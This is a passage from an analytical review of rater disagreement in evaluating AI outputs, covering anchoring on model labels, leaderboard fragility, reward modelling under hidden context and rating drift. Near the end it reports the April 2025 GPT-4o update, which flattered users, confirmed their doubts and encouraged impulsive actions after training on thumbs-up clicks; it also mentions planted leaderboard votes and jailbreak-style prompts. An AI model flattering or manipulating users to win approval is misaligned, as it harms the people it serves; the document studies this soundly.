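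Groups were less likely to resolve a case if their members blamed their disagreement on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. Personal taste had the largest effect. According to the researchers' statistical model, if a group that didn't mention taste had a 50% chance of resolving a case, an otherwise similar group whose members all blamed taste would have about a 10% chance. For a vague definition, the figure would be about 19%. In the cases that groups did resolve, workers often said someone had pointed out a detail the others had missed or an assumption the text didn't support.

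This fits the distinction between error and taste well, but the fit may be misleading because the model used the reasons that workers gave after the discussion, when they already knew how it had gone. People who fail to persuade each other may decide that the question must be subjective, so the failure could have led to the reason they gave, rather than resulted from it. Workers also chose reasons before the discussion, which would make a fairer test.

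Two other results bear on whether the agreement came from persuasion or pressure. A lone dissenter was not especially likely to give way to two others, as groups split two against one had about half the odds of resolving a case compared with groups reduced to one against one. But groups were more likely to agree if one member wrote much more than another, which could mean that this person had the best argument or that the others gave up. The researchers had also offered a bonus when the whole group chose the correct answer, so a worker who held out might cost everyone money.

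The study's design would allow a better check, because up to 16 separate groups discussed each of the ten most ambiguous texts in each task. If most groups that resolved a case chose the same label, the discussions probably brought out something in the text, whereas an even split between "sarcastic" and "not sarcastic" would mean that the result depended on who was in the group. Baig and colleagues' study of research proposals amounts to a version of this test. Separate pairs agreed with one another no more after their discussions than before, so talking seems to have produced little that other people could find for themselves.

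### Seeing the model's label first

Some annotation projects save time by showing raters a language model's label, which they can accept or change. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tried annotation with and without such labels. TREC is a long-running series of competitions for search systems. In this track, systems answered questions with citations, and both human annotators and GPT-4o judged whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all.

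Annotators gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw its label first. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose from about 0.33 to 0.57 when calculated from the published results, so a more lopsided mix of labels doesn't explain the increase. But the 14 topics they judged with GPT-4o's labels were different from the 22 they judged from scratch, and may have been easier.

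If the labels did cause the rise, they may have helped annotators correct mistakes, or they may have anchored their judgements. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one sees. Seeing a label can help an annotator who skimmed the passage correct a mistake by prompting a second look. Thakur and colleagues found that annotators sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a long passage.

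The change was largest for "partial support", the vaguest label. When GPT-4o had chosen it, annotators agreed 33% of the time if they worked from scratch and 59% of the time if they saw the label. But when GPT-4o had chosen "full support", annotators in both conditions overruled it with "no support" about 13% of the time, so those who saw the label evidently didn't accept it automatically. They may have treated "partial support" as a reasonable reading of a doubtful case. If so, they adopted GPT-4o's idea of where "partial" begins, much as one pair of raters might adopt another pair's rule, and neither "correction" nor "anchoring" quite describes the change.

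To check which labels were right, the researchers had another person judge 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. Where annotators had labelled from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the annotator 31% of the time. This supports correction, since it suggests that GPT-4o was often closer to what a careful reader would decide.

But the human judge also matched GPT-4o's labels more often than the annotators' (52% to 37%) in the other condition, where the annotators had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it. If they had overruled it only when it was clearly wrong, the judge should have sided with them. The judge may have been unusually lenient, as half of the judge's labels were "full support", while the annotators' most common label for the same cases was "no support". GPT-4o was also more lenient than the annotators, so a lenient judge would match it more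 often even if GPT-4o's labels were no more accurate.

These checks cover only cases where people and GPT-4o still disagreed. They leave out cases where an annotator accepted a wrong label, which is where anchoring would cause errors. The planted-vote experiment suggests a way to find those cases. Researchers could give every annotator the same sentences and secretly replace some of GPT-4o's labels with wrong ones. Annotators who treat the labels as a reason to look again should accept most of the right ones and reject most of the wrong ones, whereas anchored annotators would accept many of both.

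Model labels also weaken the test of comparing separate groups. Raters at two companies on different continents, who have never met, might agree closely because both companies showed them labels from the same model, without knowing that they shared this influence.

### Believing that a person made it

People can also be swayed by who they think made a work. In many experiments, people rate the same painting or piece of music lower when researchers tell them that an AI made it. Only the label changes, so these experiments show that believing an AI made a work can make people like it less. The experiments don't test what happens without a label, when people have to guess who made the work and may use their own enjoyment as a clue.

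In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied such guesses in two public datasets. The first comes from a test that Scott Alexander ran on Astral Codex Ten in 2024. Readers looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, said whether a human had made each one, and then named their favourite. The typical reader got 60% of the guesses right.

Of the 9,152 people who had judged their own favourite picture, 76.6% thought a human had made it, compared with 54.6% of other people judging the same pictures. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for each person's general tendency to answer "human" and for how human each picture looked to everyone. The link was positive for all 50 pictures, and about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones. It was just as strong among people who had seen none of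 the pictures before, so people weren't simply recognising famous paintings.

Dislike of AI art explains at most part of the link between belief and liking. The link was strongest among people with the lowest opinion of AI art (24.8 points), as one would expect if belief drives liking. But it was still 16.6 points among those with the highest opinion, who had less reason to mind that an AI had made a picture. Even among those with the lowest opinion, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and four in five of them believed that a human had made it.

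People named their favourite picture only after making all their guesses, so they may have picked it from those they already thought were human-made. The second set of data, from an experiment by Porter and Machery, avoids this problem because its 230 participants rated each of ten poems before saying whether a human or an AI had written it. For each extra point they gave a poem for quality, on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say "human". Quality was a poor clue, because ChatGPT's poems averaged 5.30, while those by Shakespeare, Dickinson and other human poets averaged 4.18. Participants guessed correctly only 47.3% of the time.

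Another 466 people in the same experiment were told, truthfully or not, who had written the poems. Those told that a named poet wrote them rated them 0.81 points higher than those told that an AI program did. Without labels, people rated the poems they believed to be human-made 0.89 points higher than the others. The two gaps are similar, but only the first shows the effect of belief on ratings, and part of it may come from the poets' fame. The second could also arise because people assumed that the poems they liked were written by humans.

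Some people did reason in this way. When people explained a guess by mentioning beauty, emotion or meaning, they had answered "human" 80% of the time for pictures and 90% for poems. But only 1.7% of the explanations for pictures and 8.5% of those for poems mentioned these qualities. Chen and colleagues point out that a third factor, such as a feeling that the work has a purpose, might raise both judgements, and that people may want their answers to be consistent. An earlier study of 65 people found the same link whichever question came first, which doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

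A proposed experiment could test whether enjoying a picture leads people to believe a human made it, or whether the belief leads to the enjoyment. People sometimes mistake a good mood for a reaction to whatever is in front of them, and stop when someone points out the mood's source. If people treat their enjoyment of a picture as evidence of a human artist, reminding them that some of it has another cause should weaken the link between liking and belief, but if the belief comes first, the reminder should make little difference.

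Guesses about authorship can make raters disagree. People attributed the AI-written poems to a human 61% of the time, so two readers of the same poem might hold different beliefs about its author up to 48% of the time. If those beliefs affect how much they like the poem, some of their disagreement is about the author rather than the text. Labelling the poem as human-written or AI-written would give both readers the same belief, whether or not the label was accurate. Their scores might then move closer together even though neither had noticed anything new in the text. But if art gets its meaning from its context, as Frank Lantz argues, an accurate label may also help readers judge the poem better.

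### Reading text from the same few models

AI text may also influence taste because it is so widespread. Different models often answer alike, as Jiang and colleagues found, so people who read a lot of AI writing may come to expect its rhythm and structure, and rate human writing lower when it lacks them. Raters around the world would then agree more. Under the test of separate groups, this agreement would count as discovery, because the groups would have no obvious contact with each other.

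The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity makes people like something more. Cutting's students came to favour paintings they had seen for a few seconds at a time, which suggests that people could grow fond of a common style. But Meskin and colleagues' students liked Kinkade's paintings less the more they saw them, and some readers seem to have turned against "delve". If some readers grow fond of chatbot prose while others tire of it, reading more text in the same style would increase disagreement between them.

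Researchers could test how reading one model's stories affects taste by randomly assigning people to one of three groups. For several weeks, one group would read stories from one model, another would read stories from a second model with a noticeably different style, and the third would read stories by many human writers. Everyone would then judge the same pairs of unfamiliar human-written stories. If reading a single model narrows taste, readers within each model group should agree with one another more than readers in the human group do. If each model group also favours stories that resemble the ones it read, and the two groups disagree with each other, then the style they read has shaped their taste, as early downloads shaped the charts in Music Lab.

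## What this means for leaderboards, benchmarks and training on preferences

Leaderboards and reward models turn many people's judgements into one number for each model or answer. Those judgements may reflect real quality, personal taste, error or other people's opinions, and the number doesn't show how much each contributed. Developers and users often need to know this to decide what to do with the number.

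### What a 55% win rate can hide

Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of battles, which is a gap of about 35 points on Chatbot Arena's scale (400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.55/0.45) = 34.9). Very different groups of raters could produce the same gap. The table assumes that raters see the same two answers each time.

| Raters | The same rater repeats their choice | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent: each picks A 55% of the time | 50.5% | 50.5% |
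| Two camps: 55% always pick A and 45% always pick B | 100% | 50.5% |
| One shared taste: A gives the better answer on 55% of prompts | 100% | 100% |

Two people drawn at random from the two camps agree as often as two indifferent people. A study that measures only agreement between people therefore can't distinguish a divided public from an indifferent one, but asking the same people again can.

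If users are all nearly indifferent, it hardly matters which model they use. If they fall into two camps, the top model is the wrong choice for 45% of them on every prompt, and letting each person use their favourite would satisfy everyone. If they share one taste, the best service would send each prompt to whichever model handles it better.

Real raters are probably somewhere in between. In the small retest of chatbot answers after three days, people repeated 68% of their choices, as they would if each picked their own favourite 80% of the time. With raters like that, a 55% win rate for A would mean that about 58% favoured A and 42% favoured B. A slim lead can therefore occur when two large groups have opposite preferences, even if individual raters are fairly inconsistent. A voting site could measure how often its voters repeat their choices by showing returning voters a saved pair of answers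 they judged some weeks earlier. About 400 repeated votes would give the repeat rate to within five percentage points.

### A public with no favourite

With three models, there may be no winner. Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters rank models A, B and C as follows.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each model therefore beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. Whichever model a company chooses, two-thirds of raters would prefer the same alternative. If every pair meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula gives all three models the same rating. Equal ratings imply that each model has a 50% chance of winning any battle, but the actual chance is always either one-third or two-thirds.

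The result also depends on how often each pair is matched, even if nobody's preferences change. If eight battles in ten are between A and B, and the other two pairs get one battle in ten each, the best-fitting ratings put A about 98 points above B, with C halfway between them.

Perfect cycles are probably rare among chatbots, because some models are better than others for nearly everyone. But match-ups can affect the ratings whenever people's preferences don't fit a single scale. Chen and colleagues report that *The Leaderboard Illusion* found Arena's rankings were sensitive to which models the site sampled and how. The paper also argued that old battles stop representing current performance as prompts change and the site retires models.

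### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model came first. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings. The method may miss a smaller set, but the recalculation confirms any change it finds. They also applied it to sports results, where the same formula ranks teams and players.

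| Data | Removals that change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, automated judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, automated judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
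| Tennis matches (ATP) | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, expert raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Both of the Chatbot Arena votes were upsets in which GPT-4-1106-preview, ranked second, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets matter so much because the best-fitting ratings make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If GPT-4-1106-preview had a predicted 90% chance of beating a weak opponent, deleting its loss to that opponent removes 0.9 of a predicted win and no actual win, so its rating must rise to make the two numbers equal again. Deleting a loss to an equal opponent removes only half a predicted win.

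The finding is less alarming than it sounds because the method searches for the worst case. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader. If GPT-4-1106-preview had been in 5,000 battles, deleting the two upsets would have raised its rating by only about 0.3 points. The top two models were practically tied, so their order meant very little. The basketball result also shows that first place can be fragile without any disagreement between judges, since the score decides who wins a game.

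Huang and colleagues think expert raters and carefully written questions probably make the MT-Bench ranking sturdier than the Arena rankings. The experts can't be the whole reason, because the MT-Bench ranking from an automated judge was also much sturdier than any Arena ranking. MT-Bench also compares only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would make a ranking harder to overturn.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 about the two upsets, it described both votes as different from what a typical user would prefer. The voters may have wanted something unusual, so their votes aren't necessarily mistakes. A site that deleted every atypical vote would get a steadier ranking partly by ignoring individual tastes.

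Leaderboards have other weaknesses that don't depend on a near tie. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking. They also cite *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that large developers could test several versions of a model privately and report only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. Votes cast after release should gradually remove an advantage due to luck, but not one gained by choosing the version that best suits the site's voters.

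### Training on pooled preferences

Developers use the same formula to train reward models, but apply it to individual answers instead of chatbots. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when raters' choices depend on "hidden context", which is anything the reward model has no information about, such as the rater's identity, instructions or passing mood.

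They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, which comes from a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who choose it over each of the other answers. With *n* answers, and *p*(*a*, *b*) for the share who choose *a* over *b*, it is (apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the order)

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

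The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins, which is also what makes upsets influential. The answer that wins most often on average therefore gets the highest score.

That answer may not be the one most people like best. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

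| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Training would favour B, although 60% of raters like A best. Without C, training would favour A. The choice between two good answers can therefore depend on which poor answer raters also saw. Some people would call B the fairer result because nobody ranks it last, but a developer who simply trains on pooled choices adopts this rule without deciding to.

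Raters could also exploit the rule. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with its 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. A paid annotator probably has little to gain from misreporting, but people who want a public chatbot to favour their politics might gain something.

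Pooled choices also lose information about how much people care. In the researchers' main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college, and its users choose which information they want to see. Most come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and inconveniences everyone else by 1 point. If 20% of students have low incomes, mentioning the grants benefits students by 1.2 points on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of students choose answers that leave the grants out, so training makes the chatbot mention them less.

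Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use people's pooled choices to rank outputs correctly by average benefit, however many choices it has, because a choice doesn't record how strong the preference was. Asking for scores would help, but it would also give more influence to people who hold extreme views or exaggerate.

Pooling judgements works when hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer. The reward model then ranks the answers by their average benefit. With enough data, random errors therefore do little harm, but lasting differences in what people want can change which answer ranks first.

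### Labels from different years

When testers' standards drift, a company can mistake an improvement in its chatbot for a decline. Suppose testers rejected 20% of the chatbot's answers last year and reject 25% this year, after an update. If the same testers now reject 35% of the answers from last year's version, the update was an improvement, even though the rejection rate rose.

Old labels cause a related problem in training. A reward model may learn from labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" that raters gave over several years. If the early labels are mostly about recipes and the later, stricter ones mostly about code, the reward model may learn to score answers about code lower. Developers can check for this if they record the date of each label.

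Chen and colleagues tested a way to correct for drift, which they call re-anchoring. It uses frozen references, which in this case were unchanged models that Arena's voters continued to judge. For a model such as GPT-4-0613, the procedure was:

1. Set aside every vote on a pair that includes GPT-4-0613.
2. From the remaining pairs of unchanged models, estimate how much more often voters rejected both answers in each month than at the start, comparing each pair only with itself.
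3. Subtract that month's increase from the votes on GPT-4-0613's own pairs.
4. Check whether rejections of those pairs still rise.

If rejections of the reference pairs rose from 15% to 25% while those of GPT-4-0613's pairs rose from 18% to 29%, the correction would subtract 10 points from the 11-point rise, leaving one point. Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure for each of 18 models. Rejections rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month without the correction and 0.19 with it. With the correction, three models still had a clear rise and one had a clear fall.

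This is a strong result because the votes used to estimate the drift did not include the model being corrected. The correction works even if harder prompts caused part of the drift, provided they affected all the models similarly. But for the same reason, it can't show why the verdicts changed.

Subtracting the same number of points from every model's rejection rate is a simplification. It seems reasonable for the models on Arena, where rejections rose at similar rates for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of pairs (1.63, 1.76 and 1.75 points a month). It would fail for a much better model that voters rarely rejected, since subtracting 10 points from a rejection rate of 3% gives a negative rate.

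The unchanged reference models also become outdated, because they have no data on recent events. A platform that treated the resulting decline as a change in voters' standards would overcorrect. Chen and colleagues suggest also keeping fixed pairs of prompts and answers. This would hold the task constant, but a saved answer about the news can still become outdated. Either way, a platform has to devote some of its votes to old models that few people want to use.

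Fixing one model's rating cannot replace this correction. Huang and colleagues explain that Chatbot Arena set the rating of Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114 to give its scale a starting point, but this does not show whether voters have become stricter.

Chen and colleagues recommend asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. They also warn against removing all drift. If people are less satisfied because they now need chatbots to do harder work, a company should know that. It could publish one figure measured against a fixed standard, to show whether its models have improved, and another measured against the current standard, to show whether people are satisfied.

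### Automated judges that go out of date

A fixed automated judge is a useful reference, but it may be a poor substitute for current raters. In the ICLR study of peer reviews, human reviewers stopped giving higher scores to abstracts with elaborate wording, while a language model continued to do so. Zheng estimates that in 2023–2025, going from the middle of the range of elaborate wording to the top tenth was associated with a rise of 0.094 standard deviations in the model's score, but only 0.002 in the human scores.

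The usual check would not have revealed this. Human and model scores had a correlation of 0.245. Zheng describes that as close to the agreement between two human reviewers, which is about 0.34 in studies of academic journals.

Overall agreement between people and an automated judge hardly depends on a minor cue. If both give elaborate wording a weight of 0.08, it contributes only about 0.006 (0.08 × 0.08) to the correlation between their scores. If people then stopped caring about elaborate wording, a correlation of 0.251 would fall only to 0.245. A company could easily miss such a small fall, especially if it checked the judge on a different sample of papers.

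A small error of this kind matters more in training, because a chatbot trained to raise the judge's score can use elaborate words in every sentence, while human authors vary their wording within a limited range. The score would keep rising after people had stopped seeing improvement or had begun to dislike the style. Companies can check for this by comparing how much their judge rewards features such as length or polish with how much people reward them in recent ratings.

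Zheng expects a judge fitted to older human reviews to reward elaborate wording more than one fitted to recent reviews. The study doesn't test this, because the language model wrote all its reviews in 2025 and nobody had trained it specifically to match old ICLR scores. The evidence that automated judges go out of date is therefore indirect, and it depends on the earlier assumption that changes in the papers moved the human and model scores in the same direction.

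### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even preference data that are only seconds old can mislead. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

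OpenAI had added a reward based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers, which partly explains the sycophancy. In a statement that Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, the company said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the affair. But the company had also run A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it.

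The clicks may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time. People often enjoy praise, and may only later regret a decision that the chatbot encouraged. More clicks would not have corrected this, because they would all have measured the same immediate reaction. Better agreement between users would not have helped either, since people can agree that they enjoy being flattered.

The case doesn't show how often individual users changed their minds. The people who complained may never have liked the flattering answers, and others may have liked them throughout. The reward from clicks was also only one of several changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the problem when combined. Changing only the reward from clicks and asking the same users for their opinions weeks later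 would give stronger evidence.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This aim is sensible but hard to carry out, because later opinions take weeks to collect, fewer people will provide them, and much else may have influenced them by then. The small study that asked people to reconsider chatbot conversations had only 71 second ratings after two weeks.

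### Remedies and their costs

No single correction suits every kind of disagreement, and most need data that companies don't routinely collect.

| Remedy | Disagreement it addresses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for severity | Some raters are harsher with everything | Several ratings per output, with overlap between raters |
| Accepting several labels | More than one verdict is reasonable | New ratings that record every reasonable verdict |
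| Reporting by group | Known groups want different things | Many votes from each group, with personal details |
| Keeping the spread of ratings | Any kind, including error | A rule for using the spread |
| Personalised models | Individuals have lasting preferences | Repeated judgements from each user |

**Correcting for severity.** Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a model from educational testing to correct the scores of news summaries. It describes the odds that a rater gives one score rather than the score just below it:

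$$\log \frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

Here *θ*<sub>n</sub> is the quality of summary *n*, *δ*<sub>i</sub> is how hard it is to score well on criterion *i*, and *ρ*<sub>j</sub> is the severity of rater *j*. The last term, *τ*<sub>jk</sub>, is rater *j*'s threshold between scores *k* − 1 and *k*, which allows for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

The calculation needs raters to overlap. If one team judges only model A and another only model B, nobody can tell whether A is worse or its raters are harsher. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per output, which can make a project several times more expensive. Many summaries in the OpenAI data had only one rater, but there was enough overlap because most raters scored all 19 versions of each article's summary.

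The corrected ranking put two models trained on human feedback first, but it calls for some caution because the researchers couldn't estimate a version of the calculation that included the models as a factor. A rater's severity may also reflect skill, as it probably did when professional translators scored bad machine translations lower than crowd workers did. If all raters become stricter together, comparing them with one another won't reveal the change.

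**Accepting several labels.** Suppose 100 raters all think a comment could reasonably be called toxic or not toxic, but 80 choose "toxic" when they have to pick one. An automated judge that answers "not toxic" is then marked wrong, even though all the raters consider that answer reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable.

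Most existing datasets record only forced choices, so this method requires collecting at least some new ratings. It is an easy first check because it can remove disagreement caused by the form rather than the raters, but it can't settle a dispute between people who want opposite things, such as a religious and a secular reply to a bereaved user.

Measuring a 55% win rate to within five percentage points takes about 380 votes for one pair of models. Reporting it separately for ten groups, with the same precision for each, takes about 3,800. That is a lot of votes to collect when most disagreement seems to lie within groups of the same age or nationality rather than between them.

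Separate figures still help find people whom an average overlooks. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether a language model can replace a human rater. For each item, the test draws several human labels, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes across the whole set. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than about 10%. Of 201 model-dataset combinations, 35% passed with a standard prompt and 47% when the researchers chose the best of five ways of prompting each model.

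The test pools all raters, so a model can pass even if its labels don't fit those of a smaller group. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest also running it within each group, but this requires knowing which group each label came from. Like other measures of overall agreement, the test could also miss a small change in how people judge one feature, such as elaborate wording.

A reward model can estimate the range of scores that different people might give an answer, instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Without being told which instruction each rater had followed, the model estimated a wider spread of scores, relative to the differences between answers, when it learned from both sets of choices together than when it learned from either alone.

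They also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. One of the models that estimated a spread initially did so for 32%. But when the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its spread instead of the average, the figure fell to 13%. Its accuracy in identifying helpful answers stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

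So the improvement came from using the spread cautiously. But because the researchers used the lowest 1% of the estimated range, an answer that a small minority strongly disliked could score badly even if everyone else loved it. A chatbot trained this way might avoid anything distinctive. The spread also mixes error with differences in taste, unless the developer collects repeated ratings to separate them.

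**Personalised models.** If 55% of people always prefer one kind of answer and 45% always prefer another, a model that adapts to each person could satisfy everyone. If people are nearly indifferent, such a model would mostly learn their random choices. Repeated votes by the same people can help distinguish these cases, so they are also a good way to find out whether personalisation is worth paying for.

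The problem is greatest for new users, about whom the model knows little. In the study of taste in art, predictions were far from perfect even with 100 scores from a person, and few chatbot users would rate 100 answers before expecting good service. A developer could learn from their clicks instead, but the GPT-4o update shows the danger of relying on immediate approval. A model trained on each user's immediate approval may learn to flatter them in the way they like best. To avoid this, the developer would need to ask at least some users what they think of the same answers after they have acted on them.
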